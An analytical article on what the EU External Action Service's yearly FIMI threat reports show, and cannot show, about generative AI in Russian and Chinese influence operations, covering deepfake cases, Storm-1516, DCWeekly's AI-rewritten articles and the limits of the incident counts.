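# What the EU External Action Service's threat reports say about generative AI in Russian and Chinese influence operations

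## How the EU's diplomatic service records foreign information manipulation

The European External Action Service (EEAS) is the European Union's diplomatic service. It runs the EU's delegations abroad and works under the High Representative for Foreign Affairs and Security Policy, currently Kaja Kallas. Since 2015 it has also tracked and publicly exposed Russian disinformation, and during the COVID-19 pandemic it began reporting on Chinese activity too. Each year since 2023 it has published a report on what it calls foreign information manipulation and interference, or FIMI. In these reports, the EEAS also counts incidents in which Russian and Chinese operators used generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. It recorded fewer than 20 such incidents in 2023, 41 in 2024 and 147 in 2025. These figures depend on what the EEAS counts as an incident and where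 its analysts look.

### A term built around behaviour

In its first report, the EEAS (2023) defined FIMI as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that harms, or could harm, values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. State or non-state actors can carry it out, including through proxies at home or abroad.

Foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) is narrower than "disinformation" because it excludes domestic actors, but broader because the content doesn't have to be false. If a foreign government runs a thousand fake accounts that all repeat an accurate news item to make a fringe concern look popular, that is coordinated inauthentic behaviour and counts as FIMI. The definition doesn't cover a person who sincerely shares a false rumour.

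The EEAS drew the line there because behaviour comes in steps, and defenders can interrupt a step before the message reaches anyone. The reports borrow the military term "kill chain" for this. The EEAS cites a 2021 case in which an obscure marketing company asked online influencers to present allegations against the Pfizer vaccine as their own opinion. Some of the influencers recognised the approach and made it public. The company's network of fake news and lifestyle sites already existed by then, but nobody had spotted it.

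The EU's diplomatic service records a synthetic image only as one technique within a deceptive operation. An image does not count as foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) just because it is synthetic.

### What each report was for

The EEAS wanted governments, researchers and platforms to describe incidents in the same vocabulary, and its 2023 report analysed a pilot sample of 100 incidents to show that this could work. The report mentions AI once, when it describes an animated video about the supposed disadvantages of Ukraine joining NATO. The video's makers used an AI-generated voice and presented the video as an official production of the European Security and Defence College.

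After setting out its method, the EEAS (2024) explained which countermeasures fit which kind of attack, who should carry them out, and when. It timed the report for the European Parliament elections that June. The third report, published in March 2025, focused on exposing networks. According to the EEAS's web summary, *Inside the infrastructure of Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) operations*, the report's central tool is a "FIMI Exposure Matrix" for revealing how the channels in an operation connect to the state behind them. The EEAS (2026) then focused on deterrence, with a playbook for using sanctions, law enforcement, digital regulation and public resilience to make operations more expensive to run.

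The EEAS did not design any of the four reports to measure AI. It also writes as a participant, and in 2026 it said it wanted to be the operational "sword" of EU policy. This helps to explain why the reports record what operators do in much more detail than how audiences respond, though it is no reason to distrust the counts.

### From a web post to a database entry

One example in the March 2025 report is a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought a villa from King Charles. The EEAS dates the incident from 31 March to 5 April 2024.

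Detection begins with a map of known channels, which are websites or social media profiles, groups and pages. Some belong openly to a state, and researchers have tied others to one. Analysts monitor these channels for new material and expand the map by looking for unfamiliar outlets that the known ones keep amplifying. They see far more material than they could investigate, so they select items that fit the definition of FIMI and touch the EEAS's priorities. A smear against Zelenskyy easily meets both criteria. In the 2023 sample, he was the target in 40% of the cases directed at individuals.

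Analysts then gather evidence, recording each article, post or video about the villa as an "observable", either by its web address or as a file. They archive copies because operators often delete their traces afterwards. They also reconstruct the order in which channels joined in. In a typical sequence the EEAS described in 2024, someone uploads a forged document to a brand-new website, inauthentic accounts link to it, known aggregator accounts share those posts, and more established sites finally report on the "discussion". In the 2022 pilot, the median incident lasted 37 hours from the first observable to the last significant push. The villa story spread over six calendar days, which is long by comparison.

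Next, analysts code the behaviour as tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). A tactic is an operational goal, such as making a claim look credible. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, such as impersonating a newspaper. A procedure is the specific combination an operator uses, which can help identify that operator. The codes come from DISARM, an open catalogue of more than a hundred techniques. Across the 100 pilot incidents, the EEAS recorded 308 uses of 72 different techniques. The most common was creating images and videos.

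Analysts also record the use of AI at this stage. The EEAS's 2025 figure counts incidents with "AI-related TTPs", which in practice means incidents where an analyst noticed AI and coded it. An AI-written article that nobody recognised as one is not counted. Cloned voices may be easier to detect, so the counts are probably too low for text in particular.

The result goes into STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format that cybersecurity analysts devised for exchanging data on attacks. STIX represents an incident as typed objects joined by labelled relationships. For example, the relationship "targets" can join a "Threat Actor" object to a "Location" object. The villa story would become an Incident object with a name, a description, a start date and a presumed objective. It would be linked to the observables and channels, the languages and narratives involved, the techniques,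 and an Identity object for Zelenskyy as the target. Any denial would be recorded as a "Course of Action". Another organisation can load the entry into its own system and look for other incidents that involve the same channels.

Attribution is the hardest part. The EEAS sorts channels into four groups:

- **Official** channels, such as embassy accounts, belong to the state itself.
- **State-controlled** outlets are ones that a state owns, manages or edits.
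- **State-linked** channels have no visible tie, but an organisation with privileged information, such as a platform or an intelligence agency, has confirmed one.
- **State-aligned** channels behave like part of the network, without proof that they are.

The EEAS acknowledged in 2024 that analysts can use open sources to show that a set of websites publishes in coordination, but may need technical, proprietary or classified data to connect those websites to a sponsor. It classed 86% of the roughly 3,000 most active channels of 2025 only as state-aligned. It attributed 29% of incidents to Russia and 6% to China, and left 65% unattributed. All the unattributed incidents showed signs of coordination with known Russian or Chinese assets, but the EEAS inferred their link to Moscow or Beijing from such patterns.

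### Periods and sample sizes

| Report | Period covered | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 (pilot) | 1 October to 5 December 2022 | 100 |
| January 2024 | 1 December 2022 to 30 November 2023 | 750 |
| March 2025 | 4 November 2023 to 4 November 2024 | 505 |
| March 2026 | 1 January to 31 December 2025 | 540 |

The periods covered by the January 2024 and March 2025 reports overlap by almost four weeks, so an incident from November 2023 could appear in both totals. More seriously, no report's period includes the last eight weeks of 2024. Romania held the first round of its presidential election on 24 November 2024, and its Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December, after the country's intelligence services had described a coordinated campaign on TikTok. Anyone using the EEAS series to study interference in European elections will find that episode missing from the incident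 counts, although the 2025 sample covers the repeat election.

The totals also depend on the EEAS's capacity to detect manipulation, so they do not measure how much of it there was. The EEAS attributed the growth in its 2023 caseload largely to its new method, which allowed more targeted detection. In 2025 it launched a FIMI Situational Awareness Hub and expanded its monitoring.

The average incident in the 2025 sample contains more observables than in the pilot. The pilot had 993 observables in 100 incidents, or about ten each, while the 2025 sample has about 43,000 in 540, or roughly eighty each. The comparison is rough because the pilot seems to have left out retweets and the later count may not have. Still, the difference could affect how many incidents are recorded as involving AI. If one AI technique is enough for an incident to count, an incident with eighty pieces of content has more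 chances to qualify than one with ten.

### What a sample like this can show

In both 2023 and 2024, the EEAS warned that its evidence "should not be used to draw conclusions about general trends in FIMI". The 2026 report's disclaimer describes a selective and time-bound sample whose findings "do not claim to be exhaustive or representative", and a footnote adds that the EEAS doesn't cover all regions or languages. The same report also has a chapter on trends and highlights a large percentage increase in AI use, which readers tend to quote without the footnote.

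Some of the bias comes from the method. Analysts start from known channels and work outwards, so they are good at finding more of what they have found before. An operation with new infrastructure, in a language that nobody on the team monitors, could run for months without being recorded as an incident. The focus on Russia and China comes from the service's mandate. The gap between 29% and 6% doesn't measure how much more active Russia is than China, because it also reflects how well analysts have mapped each country's networks.

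The records also depend on which platforms researchers can access. In the 2023 sample, Telegram and X (formerly Twitter) were nearly level, with 496 and 452 recorded uses. In both later reports, X accounts for 88% of recorded activity. The counting units may differ between years, but operators seem unlikely to have abandoned other platforms that quickly. The EEAS explains the 2025 figure partly by the networks of fake accounts that are common on X and easy to create there. It adds that X's data are easier to get than those of most other large platforms, which restrict access. Activity in closed Facebook groups and on TikTok is under-recorded to an unknown degree.

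The sample can establish that a particular operator has used a particular technique at least a certain number of times, and it can show which channels repeatedly appear together. It can't show what share of all Russian or Chinese operations use AI. A change from one year to the next may reflect a change in the monitoring, so concluding that the operations themselves changed requires a separate argument.

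### Four things "effect" can mean

People who ask whether AI made influence operations more effective may mean any of four things. *Output* is how much content an operation makes. *Reach* is how many people are shown that content. *Organic engagement* is views, shares and comments from real people rather than the operation's own accounts. The fourth is *changed beliefs or votes*. The first two measure an operation's scale and the last two measure its impact, and a very large operation can have no impact.

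The EEAS measures output best, because its database is designed to count observables, channels and languages. Reach is harder to measure reliably, because operators fake it. Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that clones the websites of established news outlets such as *Der Spiegel*, has used networks of X accounts to inflate its view counts, and the EEAS found that this produced no authentic engagement. In its later reports, the EEAS also assesses organic engagement, but mostly in words such as "low" or "limited", without a threshold that an outsider could check.

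The incident data don't measure effects on beliefs or votes. In the "Effect" section of the pilot report, the EEAS lists reach, engagement and changes in offline behaviour as possible measures but applies none of them. The figures that follow cover countermeasures. Analysts found no response to 80 of the 100 incidents, and half of the 28 recorded responses were denials by someone involved. None of the eleven kinds of object in the pilot's data scheme records how audiences reacted. Finding out whether the villa story changed anyone's opinion of Zelenskyy would take surveys or experiments, and in a 2024 report the EEAS named public opinion research as something to combine with its own analysis. In the same report it wrote, without giving measurements for either claim, that many individual incidents "remain limited in their impact" but that constant manipulation can wear down trust in democracy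 over the long term.

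## The January 2024 report: AI in fewer than 20 of 750 incidents

On 23 January 2024 the EEAS published its first count of AI use in influence operations. Its analysts found AI-generated media in "less than 20" of the 750 incidents in their sample, or under 2.7%. The EEAS gave no exact number and didn't list the incidents. It described the use of AI as "minimal but attention-grabbing" and as "an evolution rather than a revolution".

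The EEAS presented this as a judgment about 2023, writing that AI was "not (yet) the biggest threat" and limiting the "evolution" sentence to operations "as observed in 2023". The sample starts on 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it covers roughly the first year in which anyone with a browser could generate fluent text for free. Later counts were much higher. Even for 2023, the figure describes only the operations that the EEAS was watching.

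### The reasoning behind the verdict

The EEAS explains the verdict in about half a page. It finds that AI helped mainly with two steps of the kill chain: "creating content" (making the text, image, audio or video) and "establishing legitimacy" (making the source look trustworthy, for instance by impersonating an official). Voice cloning can help with both, since it produces audio that can impersonate someone.

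Operators already had easy ways to create content. In the vast majority of incidents without AI, they reused memes, photos, screenshots, edited clips or articles. The chapter on elections contains examples, although the EEAS doesn't connect them to its argument about AI. Two days before Poland's 2023 parliamentary election, Polish media published a video of police at a polling station that had received a bomb threat. Accounts in Russia's network reposted the video and claimed that bombs had already gone off. They only had to write a new caption, and the real footage was probably more convincing than a synthetic explosion. In Spain, someone cloned the Community of Madrid's website and posted a warning that the former terrorist group ETA might attack polling stations. The chapter draws on 33 incidents around nine elections and doesn't mention AI in any of them.

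A fake has no effect until people see it, and operators still had to make its spread look spontaneous. In another Polish incident, a website published leaked photos and videos of a candidate, and four accounts produced more than 70% of the activity on X. A platform can detect that pattern without knowing whether the material is genuine, stolen or synthetic. The EEAS therefore concluded that existing defences, such as anti-spam measures, still applied.

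This seems right for networks of fake accounts, but less so when an operator buys an advert or real people share the fake, both of which happened in 2023.

### The fakes that the EEAS named

The EEAS mentions five fakes, but it's hard to say whether any are among the "less than 20" incidents. One predates the sample period and another came after it. The EEAS presents the British and Slovak recordings as cases others had reported. For the remaining fake, a Ukrainian video from November 2023, it cites a fact-checking website.

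The earliest fake dates from March 2022 and shows President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. It was crude, and Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) pointed out that the head was the wrong size for the body. It reached part of its audience through a reported hack of a Ukrainian television station that put a summary of the message on air.

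The November 2023 video was better made. In it General Valery Zaluzhny, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, appears to call Zelenskyy an enemy of the state and to urge soldiers to enter Kyiv with their weapons. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, found a real address by Zaluzhny from February 2022 that the makers had probably altered. It also noticed flashing light and unnatural movements of the eyelids and mouth. The timing may have mattered more than the technique. According to Myth Detector's *A DEEPFAKE Video Was Used to Announce Zaluzhnyi's Ouster*, the video spread on 7 and 8 November. Zaluzhny's aide had just died when a birthday present exploded, and a Ukrainian member of parliament had posted, then retracted, a claim that Zaluzhny's dismissal was under way. (The EEAS's footnote dates the StopFake article to 11 August, apparently because someone swapped the day and the month.)

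The video of Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, can't be part of the count because it appeared in late December 2023, about four weeks after the sample closed. The EEAS writes that new accounts posing as Moldovan government channels shared it. Descriptions of its content differ, possibly because there were two clips. Radio Moldova's *A new deepfake with Maia Sandu on social networks* describes the fake president wishing Moldovans a happy New Year and asking for their votes, with comic touches. Moldova Live's *Moldova struggles to break free from the grip of Russia's AI-fueled disinformation*, which retells a POLITICO interview, describes a supposed ban on picking rose hips, which Moldovans use for a winter tea. Sandu said villagers were repeating the rose-hip story, as Rusica reported in *Maia Sandu*.

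An earlier Sandu fake would have suited the EEAS's purpose better, because it falls inside the sample period. In November 2023 a Facebook page ran a video in which someone had put Sandu's face and voice on footage of another woman. Radio Moldova reported that the page spent 2,000 to 2,500 euros advertising the video and that more than a million Facebook and Instagram users saw it. AI made the face, but the video reached its audience through paid advertising, and anti-spam measures do little against an advert the platform has accepted.

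In October 2023, a pseudonymous X account posted a recording in which Keir Starmer, then Britain's opposition leader, seems to swear at staff. The clip had more than 1.5 million views within days. The EEAS calls the audio AI-generated, but the source it cites, Full Fact's *No evidence that audio clip of Keir Starmer supposedly swearing* (2023), concluded only that AI may have produced the clip, "but we don't know that for sure". The Record's *UK opposition leader targeted by AI-generated fake audio smear* gives better support, citing private-sector and British government analyses that judged the clip to be AI-generated. The clip would not be foreign interference, though, if a domestic prankster made it.

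The Slovak recording came out two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, who led the pro-European opposition, seems to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. Kőváry Sólymos (2023) found in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* that it spread through social networks and chain emails and that tens of thousands of people heard it. Well-known people also shared it under their own names, including Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister and Supreme Court president, who had over 10,000 followers on Telegram according to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023). This is a problem for the EEAS's argument about distribution, because a search for inauthentic behaviour would have missed much of the spread. Harabin's account was authentic, and so presumably were many of the people forwarding the emails.

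### What the report attributes to Russia and China

The EEAS doesn't link any of the five fakes to Russia. It refers only to "FIMI actors", although most of the targets are obvious ones for Moscow.

Others did blame Russia, on evidence of varying quality. RBC-Ukraine's *Deepfakes with Ukraine's army chief* (2023) quotes a Ukrainian military intelligence spokesman as saying that Russians were spreading the Zaluzhny fakes to demoralise Ukrainian society. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation traced the video to the Telegram channel Radio Trukha. Myth Detector calls this a Russian channel that often spreads fakes, while StopFake notes that the channel's description mentions humorous content. Pro-Russian groups clearly helped spread the video, but it is less clear whether anyone working for the Russian state made it.

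Sandu's security adviser described the Moldovan fakes as a new phase of Russia's hybrid warfare. In the Slovak case, the link to Russia is mostly the timing. IPI's *Fake voices of Europe* records that Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, accused the United States of interfering in Slovakia on 28 September, at the start of the country's pre-election silence. The timing is consistent with a coordinated operation but doesn't prove there was one.

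The main text gives no example of Chinese operators using AI. The only trace of one is a footnote to the remark about anti-spam measures, which cites the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. ASPI's *Shadow Play* (2023) describes a network of YouTube channels that promoted pro-China and anti-US views in English, using AI-generated voiceovers and presenters. The Conversation's *An AI-driven influence operation is spreading pro-China propaganda across YouTube* puts the network at 30 or more channels, with some 4,500 videos and about 120 million views. Investigators thought the operator was probably a Mandarin speaker but couldn't identify them.

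The EEAS should have given Shadow Play more than a footnote, because of the operations cited in its discussion of AI, this is the one where AI most plausibly increased the scale. Synthetic narration makes it much easier to produce thousands of videos. The EEAS counts incidents, so a network of this size could add no more to the total than a single altered clip, though ASPI published its findings in December 2023, too late for the sample anyway. The size of the real audience is uncertain. The Record noted that the views and subscribers might be genuine, artificial or a mixture.

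The case partly supports the EEAS's point about defences. According to The Tech Tribune's *Coordinated AI Influence Campaign Floods YouTube with Pro-China Narratives*, YouTube removed at least 19 of the channels for coordinated inauthentic behaviour and spam, so its existing rules did cover the AI content. But the campaign had apparently been running since mid-2022.

### Do attackers gain more from alarm than from AI?

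The EEAS thought that, in the short term, operators were more likely to exploit public fear of AI than to automate their campaigns with it. An operator might add an AI fake to a campaign that few people would otherwise notice. Journalists would then cover the campaign because of the AI, which would give it a large audience and make the threat look bigger than it was.

The Slovak election is a useful test because the coverage was so dramatic. Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, beat Šimečka, who had led in the polls. The Dial wrote that a digitally altered video (it was in fact audio) "swung a recent national election". De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, found this explanation reductive. Fico's supporters tended to distrust pollsters and refuse to answer them, so the polls probably understated his support. Pro-Kremlin websites had been trying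 to influence Slovak opinion since at least 2010. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. Many of the people most receptive to the recording would already have suspected that the vote was rigged.

De Nadal and Jančárik don't claim that the recording had no effect. They point out that messaging apps hide how far such material spreads, and they criticise researchers who dismiss deepfakes on the grounds that few people consume misinformation. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* goes further, asserting that the recording played a key role in mobilising disenchanted voters for Fico, though it calls its analysis speculative for lack of data. Settling the question would require comparing voters who heard the recording with similar voters who didn't, which neither paper does.

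So the coverage claimed more than anyone could know, which supports part of the EEAS's argument. The part about motive is much weaker, and the EEAS itself wrote only that publicity "may be the objective". Whoever released the recording did so just as Slovak media entered a period in which they couldn't discuss the election. That timing would be an odd choice for someone hoping for press coverage, but it makes sense for someone who wants to reach voters before journalists can debunk the story. The headlines about a stolen election came after the vote. The makers may have benefited from the alarm, but there is no sign that they planned it.

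Alarm can do damage even if no attacker wants it. De Nadal and Jančárik warn that it encourages restrictive laws and note that several governments have already criminalised false news, in some cases with prison sentences. The EEAS had trouble following its own advice against inflating the threat to elections. At the launch, Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, called disinformation a poison that can "colonise your mind" and compared malicious content to cancer. AFP's *EU warns bumper election year is 'prime target' for disinformation* reported these remarks and used the Zaluzhny video as an example of AI use.

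### Does AI help defenders more?

The EEAS also suggested that AI tools "may even hold more benefits for defenders than attackers", citing their use for training. A chatbot can teach a volunteer to program, write technical reports or investigate using public sources, and it can make existing research easier to understand.

These are plausible benefits, but the EEAS doesn't compare them with what attackers gain. Its source here is a Harvard University web page with ideas for trying out generative AI. A defender who learns to program from a chatbot can build a tool for archiving suspicious posts, but an attacker can learn the same way and build one for running fake accounts. The claim is a guess, and in 2023 there was little evidence for or against it.

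AFP took the EEAS to mean that AI would help defenders spot fakes. That is a different claim, and the examples let us check it a little. StopFake ran the Zaluzhny video through an automated detector, which rated it suspicious. StopFake also found the probable original by reverse image search, which is stronger evidence because anyone can compare the two videos.

Fake audio is harder to debunk because there may be no original to find. In a second fake recording from October 2023, Keir Starmer appears to say that he hates Liverpool. Full Fact's *Likely AI deepfake supposedly of Keir Starmer saying he hates Liverpool* explains that such a clip is difficult to disprove when it contains no specific names or identifiable background noise. Full Fact couldn't rule out an impersonator or ordinary editing. The recording reappeared online just before Labour's 2025 conference, and one post on X had more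 than 270,000 views when Full Fact published *Debunked Keir Starmer audio reappears ahead of Labour conference in Liverpool* (2025).

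## The March 2025 report: 41 AI cases, lower costs and no clear gain in impact

In its next report, published on 19 March 2025, the EEAS (2025) found AI in 41 of 505 incidents, or about 8%. The share had more than tripled since the previous count, while the sample had shrunk by a third. Operators used AI mainly to make deepfake audio and video and to post automatically through bot networks.

Counting the bots makes the figure harder to compare with the one for 2023. The January 2024 figure covered AI-generated media. A bot that reposts links on a schedule doesn't generate any media, and people ran such bots long before ChatGPT. Some of the increase may therefore come from a wider definition, but probably not all of it, since voice cloning also became cheaper and better over the same period.

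In its summary, the EEAS wrote that AI had helped operators expand their campaigns at lower cost. In the main text, it cautioned that larger scale does not necessarily mean larger impact. The count of 41 AI cases is weak evidence for either statement, because it doesn't show how much AI content each incident contained or what that content cost to make. Examining a single operation in detail gives better evidence.

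### How Storm-1516 turns a video into news

The EEAS connected 230 fake news sites and 47 of the 505 incidents to a Russia-aligned operation now usually called Storm-1516. The EEAS called it False Façade because the sites hide where their material comes from. The security company Recorded Future called it CopyCop, a name that, according to the research group EU DisinfoLab, emphasised the use of generative AI. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, instead treats CopyCop as a separate network of websites that takes part in Storm-1516's operations.

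The EEAS had first described the sites in a technical report, *Operation False Façade* (2024), when it knew of at least 23. Most had names that could belong to a local newspaper, such as Boston Times or London Crier. Eighteen sent their visitor statistics to the same tracking service, and eight used two Russian IP addresses. The count rose from 23 to 230 in less than a year, but the comparison is rough because six of the 23 entries on the original list are addresses under one technical domain.

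The fake newspaper sites filled their pages with articles from Russian state media, translated automatically into English or French and published without credit. Sometimes the translation failed and an article appeared in Russian. These articles made the sites look busy to anyone who arrived through a search or a link.

The operators then added a story of their own. They usually began with a video, sometimes with an amateur actor as the witness. A throwaway or paid account posted it, and one of the fake newspapers reported it as news. Russian state media and diplomats could then quote the newspaper, and the Pravda sites of Portal Kombat, another Russian network, translated the story for other countries. The story about King Charles's villa spread this way, which made a claim from an unknown YouTube account seem to have a British source.

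VIGINUM analysed 77 of these operations, which ran between August 2023 and 5 March 2025. Thirty-five were meant to damage the image of Ukraine, its leaders or the people around them. The most common theme, in fourteen operations, was that Zelenskyy and his circle had spent Western aid on luxuries, including yachts, a casino in Cyprus and Hitler's mountain retreat. The operators followed up some stories. In the first operation, a supposed journalist called Mohammed al-Alawi reported that Zelenskyy's mother-in-law had bought a five-million-dollar property in an Egyptian resort. In December 2023 his supposed brother accused Ukrainian intelligence of murdering al-Alawi over the report. Egyptian newspapers, which the operators had probably paid, printed the accusation, and Egypt's interior ministry had to deny it.

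The EEAS classed Storm-1516 only as state-aligned. The French government went further and blamed Russia on 6 May 2025, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025). VIGINUM had confirmed that John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia, was involved in the CopyCop sites. It had also gathered information on a suspected military intelligence officer whom others had publicly accused of financing and coordinating the operation.

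### Which steps used AI

The best evidence of AI use concerns the filler. DCWeekly, a site in the network that posed as a Washington newspaper, used a language model to rewrite and translate articles. For the other sites, the EEAS reported automated translation without naming a tool, and ordinary translation software could have done much of it. The EEAS also suspected that the operators had made the logos of eleven outlets with an image generator such as OpenAI's DALL-E 3 because the logos looked similar, which is fairly weak evidence.

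VIGINUM found deepfake videos and cloned voices, but also edited footage and hired actors, so AI was only one way of making the central lie. An actor has some advantages over a deepfake, since there are no odd eyelid movements for a fact-checker to notice and no celebrity who can deny having said the words.

Operators could carry out the remaining steps with money, accounts and basic web design. On 19 June 2024, ten days after France's president called a snap parliamentary election, they registered a web address almost identical to the governing coalition's. The fake site copied the coalition's visual style and offered voters 100 euros for their support. Voters were to claim the money by emailing their social security number to a genuine party address.

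### Why the count misses AI-written text

Storm-1516 accounts for 47 incidents, while the EEAS found AI in only 41 incidents across all operations. The EEAS therefore did not code at least six Storm-1516 incidents as using AI. The number is probably much higher, because the 41 also include incidents by other operators.

If an incident consists of an actor's video and the posts that spread it, an analyst can reasonably leave out the hundreds of unrelated articles on the site that hosted the story. But the count then excludes the work for which Storm-1516 most clearly used AI.

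Analysts may also fail to recognise AI-written text. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) could date DCWeekly's switch to AI only because they had a nearly complete archive of the site and the site's operators were careless. Until 20 September 2023, every story was a near-verbatim copy of one published elsewhere. From that day, searching for a phrase from a DCWeekly article found no match elsewhere, although the facts, quotations and pictures often still matched a story another outlet had published the same day. One of the first rewritten articles carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views might not be those of Fox News.

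Only a few of the later articles contained leftovers like this. The others read like fluent, unremarkable news. Rewriting also removes a clue that analysts depend on, because copied text is one of the simplest ways to connect a fake newspaper to Russian state media.

Deepfakes are easier to notice than AI-written articles. When a president or general appears to say something outrageous, journalists check the recording and the victim denies it. Few people would check a dull article about the American tax authority. The EEAS's finding that operators used AI mainly for deepfakes and bots may therefore partly reflect which uses attract attention.

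### A cloned voice in Moldova

The EEAS recorded a deepfake that imitated President Sandu's voice among the material aimed at Moldova's 2024 presidential election and referendum. This is the kind of AI use that the EEAS is likely to detect. The first round of the election and the referendum, on making EU membership a constitutional goal, took place on 20 October. The presidential runoff followed on 3 November, one day before the EEAS's sample closed.

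Moldova had already seen similar fakes in 2023. Sandu won the runoff, and the referendum passed by less than one percentage point. Neither result shows whether the fake voice influenced voters, but the referendum was close enough that even a slight effect on turnout could have mattered.

### Chinese public relations firms

For China, the EEAS examined public relations firms that run networks of fake news sites, with HaiEnergy and Volume News as its examples. Like Storm-1516's sites, they imitate independent media, but the business behind them is different because a firm can sell placement on its sites. This puts a company between the message and whoever wanted it published, and the company may have more reason to care about how many articles it places than how many people read them.

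A network like this can run entirely on copied articles and press releases, so its existence isn't evidence of AI use. On AI, the EEAS forecast that China would experiment more with new technology. A year later, its *Report on FIMI Threats* (2026) had a section on AI in Chinese operations, under a heading that begins "Cheap and Fast".

### What AI changed at DCWeekly

The DCWeekly study is a good test of the EEAS's verdict because the same site ran first without AI and then with it. Wack and colleagues downloaded the site's posts after identifying the operation but before anyone exposed it publicly. They analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

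After the switch, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the period before AI. The baseline excludes the two months just before the switch, when output had fallen sharply, because including them would have made the effect look larger. AI may not be the only cause of the increase. The operators may have received more money or hired more staff at the same time, and the study has no similar site without AI for comparison.

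Leaked notes show that, besides rewriting source articles, the model scored them for importance and explained each score. The operators presumably used the scores to choose what to publish. The model also changed the articles' political slant. According to one note, the finished article "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". Before the switch to AI, DCWeekly had copied mostly from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, whose articles already had a suitable tone. With AI, it could take a story from Fox News and rewrite it in that tone.

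Wack and colleagues also conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics, but their evidence for this is weaker. They used a statistical model to estimate the proportion *pᵢ* of each article on each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the mixture becomes more even. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though they describe it as almost double. More importantly, entropy measures the mix of topics within each article rather than across the site, so a site with 28 articles, each on a different single topic, would score zero. A separate classifier gives clearer evidence that the subject matter changed. On its scale from 0 to 1, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. Guns and crime both became more prominent even after the researchers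 allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

To test persuasion, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults in a survey experiment with 880 usable responses. Participants rated how much they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (*P* = 0.513).

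This result is better for the AI than it may seem, because the older articles came from established outlets that write for a partisan audience, not from DCWeekly's own staff. The model's text was roughly as persuasive, and using the model made the copying harder to detect. Still, a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two sets of articles were equally persuasive, and ten articles per period on one subject is a small sample.

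If each article is about as persuasive as before and there are 2.4 times as many, the total impact should grow, provided that people read the extra articles. The study doesn't measure whether they did. Its participants had agreed to read an article for a survey, whereas DCWeekly had to compete for readers online. The researchers also had no figures for the operators' costs, so the EEAS's claim about lower costs remains plausible but unmeasured. The survey didn't follow participants to see whether their opinions lasted.

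AI multiplied the filler, but the operation's main product was a small number of invented stories. DCWeekly published an average of more than 90 articles a day over the eight months, while VIGINUM's 77 operations work out at about four a month for the whole of Storm-1516. VIGINUM's list may be incomplete, but the gap is large. One invented story, about Zelenskyy buying luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, and members of the US Congress repeated it. Five later claims about France drew 55 million views, according to NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals*.

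The filler may have helped the yacht story by making DCWeekly look like a real newspaper, or hardly anyone who shared the story may have looked at the rest of the site. The survey didn't test this, but an experiment could, by showing people the same invented story on a nearly empty site and on one full of routine news, then comparing how many believed it or wanted to share it.

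## The March 2026 report: AI in 27% of incidents, with little response from audiences

In its fourth report, the EEAS recorded AI in 147 of the 540 incidents it analysed for 2025, or 27%. The number of cases rose 259% from 41 the year before. The EEAS concluded that Russian and Chinese operators had "fully embedded" AI tools in their work, but it found that most operations still got little response from real people.

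### How far the three counts can be compared

| Report | What the EEAS counted | Incidents with AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI-generated media | fewer than 20 of 750 | under 2.7% |
| March 2025 | AI use, including automated posting by bots | 41 of 505 | 8% |
| March 2026 | "AI-related TTPs" | 147 of 540 | 27% |

The share of incidents involving AI at least tripled twice, but the definition has also widened since 2023. In the latest report, the EEAS counts any incident in which operators used AI "to produce or distribute content". Its diagram of AI in influence operations includes bot accounts, fake personas and material that operators "simply copy/pasted" in bulk, none of which requires a generative model. The EEAS doesn't say how many of the 147 cases involved each technique, so readers can't work out how many would have met the narrower 2023 definition.

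Analysts may also have become better at noticing AI, or more inclined to look for it. The AI share also depends on which operations are in the sample. Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned operation that uses cloned voices in its videos, became much more active in 2025. If analysts logged more Overload incidents, the AI share would rise even if no other operator used AI more than before.

There may also be a bias the other way, because the average incident shrank from about 135 observables in the 2024 sample to about 80 in 2025, which left fewer chances for each one to count as involving AI. The EEAS also describes specific uses of generative AI in five of the nine operations it profiles. A real increase therefore seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

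The overall totals probably can't show whether operations grew or shrank. Recorded channels fell from about 38,000 to 10,500, and observables from about 68,000 to 43,000, in the year when AI spread through the operations. It's more likely that analysts captured fewer bots and reposts than that operations became much smaller. The trends for individual operations are more informative. Storm-1516's sources almost doubled their output, for example, while Doppelgänger's activity was stable or slightly down.

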